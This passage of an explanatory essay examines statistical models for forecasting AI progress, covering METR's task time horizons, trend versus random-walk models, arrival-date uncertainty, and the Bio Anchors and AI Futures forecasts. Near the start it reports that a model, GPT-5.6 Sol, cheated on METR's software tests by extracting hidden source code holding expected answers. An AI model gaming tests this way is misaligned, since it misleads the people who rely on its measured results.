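| o3, April 2025 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 4.3 | at least 16 | at least 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 5.1 | 11.3 to over 270 | 2.2 to over 50 |

The last two dates are when METR published its results. None of the later models' figures returned to the line. The gap widened over the first year, and even the lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model of June 2026, is more than twice the line's value.

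That last figure is very uncertain. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a range of 11.3 to more than 270 hours, or 4.6 doublings, depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR considers none of these values reliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a rough lower bound.

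The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is also sensitive to the method. In METR's March study, it falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if only the private tasks are counted, and to 7 hours 38 minutes after a rough correction for noise in the task lengths. With both changes it is 5 hours 20 minutes, still well above the predicted 3.2 hours. The prediction also changes with the new task suite. Using Costa's slope to convert the doubling time from the old scale to the new one shortens it from 207 days to 172, which raises the prediction to 4.0 hours.

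The starting point matters as much. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of METR's interval, the line reaches 5.6 hours by February 2026. That is within the 5-to-66-hour interval that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives for Claude Opus 4.6. He concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact. But underestimating the starting value would inflate every ratio in the table by the same factor, so it would not explain why the ratios grew. METR's March 2026 correction to its statistical model would not explain the growth either. It lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, but the table uses uncorrected values for the 2025 models and a corrected one for Claude Opus 4.6, so it slightly understates the growth.

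The check is evidence against a fixed line with a seven-month doubling time, but it doesn't support a random walk with the same average growth either. After one upward shock, that random walk should run parallel to the old line, at about 1.7 times its level. It would move further away only with several more upward shocks in a row or a higher drift.

This comparison will be hard to extend with later data. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 on five tasks, which included a contest to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in judging conceptual arguments. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new set of METR measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new plot adds much longer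 and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that require judgment, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations the models designed to be useful. A forecaster who wants one series from 2019 onward now has to combine measurements from three instruments.

### One trend or a change of pace?

METR's growth estimates depend strongly on the starting date. In the January 2026 data, the doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. These rates are equivalent to 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings per year.

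The ECI shows a similar change. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year on the index's current scale. Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace seems to have lasted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress.

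This is evidence against a single fixed trend, and a random walk with constant drift doesn't easily explain it either. With K at 1.09, average growth over two years would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 doublings a year, so growth of 4.1 doublings a year instead of 1.9 would be almost three standard deviations too fast. If part of that K is noise, the true K is smaller and such fast growth is even less likely under this model.

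That calculation overstates the evidence for a break. On METR's old task suite, the doubling time since 2024 is 109 days, or 3.4 doublings a year, which reduces the gap to about two standard deviations. Analysts also chose 2024 after seeing the data, as Perron did with 1929 and 1973, which makes a break look more significant than it is. The two measures are not independent evidence, since they test many of the same models.

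METR's data also cannot establish the shape of the trend. One statistical reanalysis of METR's results up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) jointly modeled the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system. It modeled ability over time as a straight line (exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four predicted held-out results almost equally well. Adding METR's older estimates, which go back to 2019, did not distinguish them either.

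The four curves are nearly identical for past dates and then diverge. Three of them eventually reach a horizon of one month, but the one that levels off almost never does. The choice among these forecasts depends on what the forecaster assumed beforehand.

METR's own comparison does not contradict this, because it tested exponential growth against much cruder alternatives. It found that exponential growth fits the horizons for 2019 to early 2025 much better than growth by a constant number of minutes a year or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. All of these comparisons are between fixed functions of time. In the reanalysis, each model's ability varied independently around its curve, so all four candidates were trend-stationary. Data that cannot distinguish a straight trend from one that bends have little chance of showing whether deviations from the trend last for one year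 or ten.

METR's investigation of Anthropic in November 2026 adds evidence from models that the public has not seen. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI. Scores for its models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

This case shows how hard it can be to tell a permanent shock from a change in drift. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone would support the view that Claude Mythos was one large step up and growth was otherwise unchanged. A DS model with constant drift predicts this pattern after a large positive shock. Anthropic's unreleased models continue along a steeper path, which makes a change in the growth rate much more likely. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic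 on the cusp of RSI?* that there are three such models and that METR's overall estimate of the acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted much of the supporting analysis, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems that help with the research. If that is right, shocks can grow over time, because a better model speeds up the work on its successor. A series that departs from its trend in either direction would then move further away from it, and φ in the equation for deviations from trend would be above 1. Neither of the two standard models allows that, and a forecaster who assumes that shocks merely persist would underestimate the spread of outcomes.

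### Compute as a common cause

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a simpler explanation of the long-run trend, in which compute drives the horizon. They write the horizon Y as a function of training compute C multiplied by A, which measures how far better methods stretch each unit of compute. Methods improve through experiments that use an amount of compute E:

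Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

A positive β slows the growth rate of A as methods improve, because new ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues then use the observation that the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If training and experimental compute grow in step, this implies

growth rate of the horizon = c · growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, growth in the horizon halves too. For OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1.

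Whitfill and colleagues checked the relationship between compute and horizon in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share training methods but differ in compute. They measured the horizons of the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred others from benchmark scores. After allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The relationship flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

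The equations also imply that methods recover from a temporary shock to compute. Suppose a shortage holds compute below its path for a year, after which compute recovers completely. Methods are then below their own path because researchers ran fewer experiments. But easier ideas remain to be found, so methods improve faster than usual until they catch up. The gap in the logarithm of A closes at a rate of β times A's normal growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year. With β set to 1 for illustration, the gap would halve in just under seven months.

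In this model, a shock to compute has a lasting effect on methods and the horizon if and only if compute never returns to its old path. If compute has a unit root, so does the horizon, and the two are cointegrated, like cost and cumulative production in Wright's law.

A chip supply shock would also affect many series at once, because AI developers depend on the same few manufacturers. Horizons and ECI scores could fall below trend at several companies in the same year and stay there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats compute growth, benchmark results and task horizons as independent trends that can corroborate one another. If they all depend on compute, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, the average of four series with the same K and a pairwise shock correlation of 0.5 has 62.5% of the step variance of a single series, compared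 with 25% if the shocks were independent.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the relationship to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than on the old trend. A random walk with drift estimated from 2018–2025 would miss this slowdown, as would a fixed trend line.

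The relationship depends on research being limited by compute rather than by the labor of researchers, human or artificial. METR's findings at Anthropic challenge that assumption. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in model improvement, and that METR attributes perhaps 80% of it to AI. These findings don't refute the model outright, because its measure of compute also includes experiments, which a company can expand without training larger models. But if AI labor can replace scarce experiments, a chip shortage would limit capabilities less than the equations imply.

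A direct test would measure whether the horizon returns to its usual relationship with compute after the two diverge. That requires horizon and compute figures for the same models, and only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's audit have both. Developers had published no usable compute figures for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one from 2026, and METR had measured none of the 35 models whose weights are public.

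## From interval width to arrival dates

Forecasters often want to know when a series will reach a given level. Dividing the margin of error for the level, in logarithms, by the annual growth rate gives a rough margin for the date. In the earlier example with 16 annual observations, the 95% interval ten years ahead extended 2.40 in logarithms either side of the DS forecast and 0.58 either side of the TS forecast. If the series grows by 0.5 a year in logarithms, the rough 95% margin for the date on which it reaches its ten-year forecast is 4.8 years either way under the DS model and about 1.2 years under the TS model.

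The same intervals around a series that grew more slowly would produce much less certain dates. With growth of 0.1 a year, the margins would be 24 years and about 6 years.

### When a random walk first reaches a threshold

Suppose the threshold lies a distance L above the current value in logarithms. For a threshold 1,000 times as high, L is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The waiting time is easiest to describe for Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, which moves at every instant instead of once a year. With drift, the time at which it first reaches the threshold follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026), a paper on signaling with diffusing particles, gives the density, which in the notation used here is

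f(t) = L / (K·√(2πt³)) · exp[−(L − μt)² / (2K²t)]

The mean is L/μ and the shape parameter is L²/K². The variance of an inverse Gaussian is the cube of its mean divided by its shape parameter, so

variance of the arrival date = L·K²/μ³

The standard deviation is therefore (K/μ)·√(L/μ). This is the spread of the accumulated shocks at the expected arrival date, K·√(L/μ), divided by the growth rate, so the rule of dividing by growth gives the right standard deviation but doesn't capture the skew. Late arrivals can be further from the average than early ones, partly because a series that falls behind has more time to accumulate shocks.

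The first crossing is not the same event as being above the threshold on a given date, because a random walk can cross and then fall back. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function,

P(crossed by t) = P(above at t) + e^(2μL/K²)·Φ[−(L + μt)/(K·√t)]

The second term covers paths that have crossed the threshold but are below it again at time t. If a series grows fourfold a year with a K of 0.6 and the threshold is 1,000 times its current value, the series has a 51% chance of being above the threshold after exactly five years and a 55% chance of having crossed it by then.

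Results in *Small drift limit theorems for random walks* (2016) imply that, after first crossing the threshold, the series spends an average of K²/(2μ²) years back below it. In this example, that is only about five weeks. For solar modules, with Farmer and Lafond's downward drift of 0.10 a year and K of 0.15, it is 1.1 years. Anyone forecasting when solar power will become cheaper than a rival therefore needs to specify whether a brief dip counts. This problem does not arise for a series of record scores, because the record never falls.

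Infrequent observations also delay the recorded date, because a walk with yearly steps usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. Burnashev and Tchamkerten (2010) show in *Tracking a Random Walk First-Passage Time Through Noisy Observations* that the average crossing time of such a walk lies between L/μ and L/μ + 2 + 4K/μ. In the fourfold-growth example, the actual delay is about 0.6 years.

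They also examine how well an observer can date the crossing when the observations contain noise that accumulates over time. If this noise has the same variance as the walk's steps, the observer's average error for a distant threshold is about 70% of the error from ignoring the data and estimating the date as L/μ. Having the complete later record does not reduce this error. A benchmark that gradually becomes a worse measure of the ability it is supposed to track would create this kind of noise, so when AI reached some level of capability could remain uncertain long afterwards.

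### When a fixed trend reaches it

In a trend-stationary model, the trend line reaches the threshold on a single date. If the series is one standard deviation off the line, the crossing moves by about σ/b years, however distant the threshold is. If the line is known, a forecast of a crossing in 2050 is therefore as precise as a forecast of one in 2030.

However, the forecaster has to estimate the line. An error in its slope shifts the crossing date by the error times the distance from the mean date of the data to the crossing date, divided by b. This part of the date error grows with the distance to the threshold, as it does in forecasts of levels.

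### Fourfold growth and ten years of data

As an example, suppose a series has ten observed yearly changes and grows by a factor of four a year on average, so μ and b are both ln 4, or 1.39. The changes have a standard deviation of 0.6. K is then 0.6 under DS, and σ is 0.6/√2, or 0.42, under TS with independent deviations. A threshold 1,000 times the current level is about five years away, and one a million times the current level is about ten years away. The table gives approximate standard deviations of the arrival date, in years.

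| Source of uncertainty | DS, 1,000 times | TS, 1,000 times | DS, a million times | TS, a million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future shocks or deviation | 0.97 | 0.31 | 1.37 | 0.31 |
| Estimated trend | 0.68 | 0.31 | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| Both together | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

(The two sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.)

The DS spread is nearly three times the TS spread for the nearer threshold and about three and a half times for the further one. Both spreads are still modest in absolute terms because the series grows so fast. A forecaster who confused the two models would misstate the uncertainty by only a year or so.

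At ten years, accumulated shocks and the error in the drift contribute equally to the DS figure. The error in the drift also makes long delays more likely. The 90% interval for the drift is 1.39 ± 0.31. The series reaches the further threshold 1.8 years early if the true drift is at the top of that range and 2.9 years late if it is at the bottom.

### One growth rate per simulation

Forecasters often use simulation to produce a distribution of arrival dates. Typically, each run draws a growth rate at random, extends the series along a smooth curve until it meets the threshold, and records the date. They then use the spread of dates across thousands of runs as the forecast interval.

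If the drawn growth rates have a standard deviation of s, the level h years ahead has a variance of h²·s². If s equals the standard error of the drift, K/√m, this variance is h²·K²/m, which is the estimation term in the DS formula. The formula's other term, h·K², is missing because each run grows at the same rate every year. This leaves out a share m/(m + h) of the total DS variance.

With ten observed changes, that share is 67% at five years and 50% at ten. In the fourfold-growth example, one draw per run would give a standard deviation of 0.7 years instead of 1.2 for the nearer threshold, and 1.4 instead of 1.9 for the further one. Adding a random step with standard deviation K to every simulated year would restore the missing part.

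A wide distribution of growth rates can hide the omission. Suppose the modeler doubts that past growth is a good guide and sets s at 0.5, so that one standard deviation either way means growth of 2.4 or 6.6 times a year. Without yearly shocks, the standard deviation of the arrival date is about 1.8 years for the nearer threshold and 3.6 for the further one. With them it is 2.0 and 3.8, which is hardly different. (These figures are rough, since such a wide range of growth rates makes the dates strongly skewed.)

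Omitting the shocks still matters for the next year or two. One year ahead, the standard deviation of the level should be 0.78, but the simulation without shocks gives 0.5. A run that is ahead after one year in this simulation also stays ahead, by a growing margin, so a forecaster who took the simulation literally could work out the growth rate exactly from a single year of new data.

### Cotra's compute model

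Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, was among the most influential AI forecasts of its time. She first estimated how much computation it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She combined six estimates based on biology, ranging from the computation a human brain performs during childhood to all the computation performed during the evolution of animals with nervous systems. She then forecast how fast computation would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would grow, which gave a median date of about 2052.

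The compute requirement in this model is extremely uncertain, with non-negligible probability from 10^24 to 10^50 operations. But *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the forecasts of prices, algorithms and spending were point estimates. Cotra's model therefore varies the threshold L between runs but uses the same path towards it each time, without drawing a new growth rate or adding yearly shocks.

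With a threshold this uncertain, the choice between TS and DS barely affects the spread of dates. Suppose the threshold has a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, and the computation available to developers, adjusted for better algorithms, grows 3.6-fold a year. The uncertain threshold alone gives the arrival date a standard deviation of 9.0 years. Adding thirty years of random-walk shocks with a K of 0.6 would raise that to 9.4 years, while adding deviations from a fixed line instead would leave it at about 9.0.

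The growth rate mattered far more. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports John Crox's comparison of the forecast with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra's inputs implied 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute (the algorithm-adjusted measure), but the observed figure was 10.7-fold, a difference of 1.09 a year in logarithms. A random walk with a K of 0.6 would have to be about four standard deviations above its expected path to make up that gap over five years, so including yearly shocks in the forecast would not have accounted for it.

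Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work on that goal directly. Later research suggested that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. The retrospective estimates algorithmic progress at the frontier at about 200% a year, compared with roughly 30% in the forecast.

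The DS formula does not cover this kind of error, because its h² term does not account for the possibility that progress was measured on the wrong task. With ten changes and a K of 0.6, the standard error of the drift is only 0.19, less than a fifth of the actual mistake.

Critics had asked for more uncertainty about growth before these data were available. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued that the distribution of dates should be wider and later, because the price of computation had recently been halving about every 3.5 years, rather than every 2.5 years as Cotra assumed. One reader replied that a wider distribution also makes early dates more likely. The criticism was right about the width, but most revisions since then have moved the date earlier.

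Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the model treated its core variables as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". His objection covers both omissions, since giving each growth rate a distribution would add the h² term, and letting the rates or levels change unpredictably over time would add further terms like those in the random walk and the wandering-drift model.

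Cotra had anticipated much of this. She called the three growth forecasts "much more tentative and unstable" than her compute distribution, encouraged readers to substitute their own, and wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She also published a spreadsheet and a sensitivity analysis. But her headline distribution did not show this uncertainty. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, it gave a probability below 10% to arrival by what is now a typical median date. Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which added AI's contribution to its own development, had a median of 2043. With the observed growth rates, its median is 2030.

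### METR's date for one-month tasks

METR's forecast starts from a measured series instead of a biological comparison. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% task time horizon to estimate when the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours. They chose one month partly because new employees often start to generate economic value after about that long.

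To measure uncertainty, they made 10,000 random changes to their past data. These included resampling the tasks, the repeated attempts and the AI models, and adding noise to the human completion times. Each altered dataset produced a new line and therefore a new date. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. (The paper's introduction gives a wider range, from mid-2028 to mid-2031.)

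This procedure draws one slope and one starting level per run. It accounts for uncertainty in the estimated line but omits future shocks, even the stationary deviations from trend that a trend-stationary forecast should include. Kwa and colleagues say that the interval also omits future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, and that these two sources account for most of their uncertainty.

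A random walk could give a narrower or a much wider interval than the one METR published. The line rises by about 1.8 doublings a year, the data cover about six years, and the threshold was about 4.2 years away. With these values, the DS formula gives an 80% interval of roughly 3.9·K years, with K in doublings. The estimates of K in the previous section ranged from 0.21 to 1.09, depending on whether one particular model was included, so the interval could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.2 years wide. A K of about half a doubling would reproduce METR's two years. The data are too poor to show whether leaving out the shocks made METR's interval too narrow.

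Kwa and colleagues had only 12 frontier models, and a straight line fitted them very well. They say they did not use a model with random shocks or more flexible curves because they expected the extra parameters to overfit. They also note that stochastic models which can grow to infinity, such as David Roodman's model of the world economy, often have large uncertainties. They accept that a long-term forecast may need such uncertainty, but they discuss its possible causes without quantifying them. This is a reasonable defense of the central line, but it does not support reading the two-year interval as a full forecast interval.

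Their appendix shows why the slope matters more than the starting level. OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, AI would reach a one-month horizon after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

The definition of the threshold can also affect the date more than the choice of model. Horizons at an 80% success rate are one-sixth to one-quarter as long as those at 50%, so requiring 80% success would delay the date by 1.1 to 1.5 years on the seven-month trend. In a separate experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same software issues, and AI performance matched predictions based on the contractors' times. Defining a month-long task by the maintainers' speed would therefore add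 about 1.3 to 2.4 years.

Later users of METR's data have kept the same design. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to a workweek, a workmonth and a 2,000-hour workyear by resampling the models 10,000 times. It fits one line from 2019 and another from 2023, and explains that its bands reflect variation across the selected models, not uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. The resampling treats each model as independent evidence about a line, so if the series is really a random walk, the bands will understate even the uncertainty in the slope.

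### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures model, from a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, uses METR's trend as one part of a larger simulation of AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the December 2025 version. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that can do all the coding at a leading AI developer.

The modelers extend the time horizon and guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. They then adjust the path for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that successive doublings become easier or harder. Each simulation runs the same equations with different parameter values. They describe no random shocks to progress from one year to the next, so each run again depends on a single draw of the parameters.

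As an alternative, Kokotajlo asks whether the model should include some chance each year that a new research paradigm changes the slope of the trend. Each such change would be a new shock to the drift rather than the level, as in the wandering-drift model.

The drawn parameters vary so widely that yearly shocks to the level would add little to the spread, even if they moved the arrival date by a year or two. Lifland's median from the model was late 2030, with a 90th percentile of 2062. After adjusting by hand for factors outside the model, he gave a median of mid-2032, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085, a range of nearly six decades.

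Much of that range comes from whether growth accelerates. The parameter that controls this sets how long each doubling of the horizon takes compared with the one before. If the first doubling takes d years and each later one takes r times as long as the last, n doublings take

d·(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) years

When r is below 1, infinitely many doublings take only d/(1 − r) years, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The argument for such a curve is that an AI system able to outperform people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

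The table applies this to the fourfold-growth example, where the first doubling takes six months.

| Each doubling takes | 1,000 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
| The same time | 5.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 7.9 years | 28 years |

For the further threshold, these small changes in the speed of successive doublings move the date by far more than the DS standard deviation of 1.9 years. The real model is similarly sensitive. Changing this one parameter can move the date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, or later if doublings get hard enough. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing accelerating growth with a plain exponential moves his date from 2029 to 2034. A plain exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gives 2030.

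Past data provide little information about this parameter, for the same reason that they could not distinguish METR's four candidate curves. The required horizon is also a guess. Kokotajlo wonders whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to reach 100 years. About ten doublings separate the two, which would take 3.4 years at four months per doubling and 5.8 years at METR's original rate.

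An earlier version of the model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. Critics argued that the model's many hand-picked parameters made it reflect the group's intuitions more than it extrapolated a trend. They also objected to the accelerating curve. Late in such a curve, the horizon could grow from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks, too little time for computing power, data or staff to change much.

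Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes, and Lifland agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason for distrust. But they did not think simple extrapolation alone could forecast a milestone like superhuman coders, which they still considered a serious possibility by 2027. Their defense supports that possibility better than it supports the exact shape of the distribution, which depends on guesses that cannot be checked against the data.

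The December 2025 revision moved the median for full automation of coding about three to five years later. Most of the change came from the model and not from new observations. For a closely related milestone, the superhuman coder, the authors attribute about two years of a five-year delay to a smaller benefit from AI's help with research. The old version had implicitly assumed that improvements in software do not get harder to find, which the authors say they had not realized. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year, the need for computing power to run experiments for another, and revised parameter estimates for the last. (Corrections in January 2026 shifted the published comparison slightly.)

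A revision of that size is larger than any gap between TS and DS in the worked example. It also supports Lifland's practice of widening the model's distribution by hand. The old model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030 because he expected unknown errors to make the model's date too early.

Drawing parameters once per run also links the milestone's date to the speed of progress after it. The model simulates progress beyond automated coding, and in 17% of all runs, improvements in AI's research judgment alone would speed up progress at least as aggressively as the old model assumed. The share rises to 35% among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, because some of the parameters that bring the milestone forward also speed up what follows. If early arrival were due to a few lucky years, it would be unrelated to later speed. Kokotajlo himself doubts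 the link, since developers would have accumulated much more computing power by the time of a late milestone.

### Updating after a surprising year

In the worked example, the series is expected to grow fourfold next year. If it grows eightfold instead, the models give different estimates of how much sooner it will reach a threshold 1,000 times its current level.

| Model | Change in expected arrival | Growth expected the year after |
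|---|---|---|
| TS, known line | None | 2 times |
| TS, line refitted | 0.2 years earlier | About 2.5 times |
| DS, known drift | 0.5 years earlier | 4 times |
| DS, drift re-estimated | 0.7 years earlier | 4.3 times |
| One growth rate per run, taken literally | 1.7 years earlier | 8 times |

(The TS rows assume independent deviations.)

Under TS, slower growth the following year offsets the extra growth. Under DS, the series keeps the gain, which brings the arrival date forward by the half a year an ordinary doubling would have taken, and the new observation slightly raises the estimated drift. The last row assumes that each run has a single growth rate and no other randomness, so the only runs consistent with eightfold growth this year grow eightfold every year. No careful modeler would update that far, but nothing in the simulation prevents it. The forecaster has to decide separately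 how much of the surprise was noise.

METR's series had such a year between February 2025 and February 2026, when the best measured horizon rose from one hour to about twelve. That is 3.6 doublings, while the trend of one doubling every seven months predicted 1.8. The next table shows when the horizon would reach one month under four ways of treating the faster growth.

| Treatment of the surprise | One-month horizon |
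|---|---|
| Temporary: return to the original line | May 2029 |
| Permanent: seven-month doublings from the new level | April 2028 |
| Faster trend: the doubling time since 2023, 131 days | June 2027 |
| Faster trend: the doubling time since 2024, 89 days | January 2027 |

Treating the shock as permanent rather than temporary moves the date by 13 months. Assuming the growth rate has changed moves it by a further 10 to 15 months. Measurement error also affects the date. If the twelve-hour figure should be 5 hours 20 minutes, METR's lowest alternative estimate, the permanent-shock date moves later, to November 2028, only about five months before the date on the original line.

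Kokotajlo's explanation of the acceleration is close to the second row. He thought the most likely cause was that developers began in 2024 to use much more computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts. They cannot keep increasing that use at the same pace once it makes up most of training, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate without losing the gains already made. In the terms used here, this is a run of positive, correlated shocks to a random walk, with no lasting change in the drift. He also considered it plausible, though unlikely, that the faster growth was the start of an accelerating curve.

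He said he would move his dates earlier if horizons kept growing at the recent pace or faster, or if AI revenue rose fourfold in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled or grew less than that. He most wanted repeated measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers, because he trusted that trend more than the horizon as a guide to automation. Such evidence would be used to revise the parameters between versions of the model, since each run draws them once and doesn't update them.

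In Cotra's model, a year of unexpectedly fast growth in effective compute brings every possible threshold for transformative AI closer. The model has no rule for deciding whether the growth will continue, so the forecaster has to edit the growth inputs by hand. Each time developers train a system with more computation than before and it is not transformative, the lowest thresholds also become less likely. Cotra made a small adjustment of this kind at the outset, because one of her anchors gave substantial probability to amounts of computation that developers had already used. Rapid growth without transformative AI therefore moves the forecast date earlier by bringing the remaining thresholds closer, but also later by showing that the true threshold is higher than some forecasters thought.
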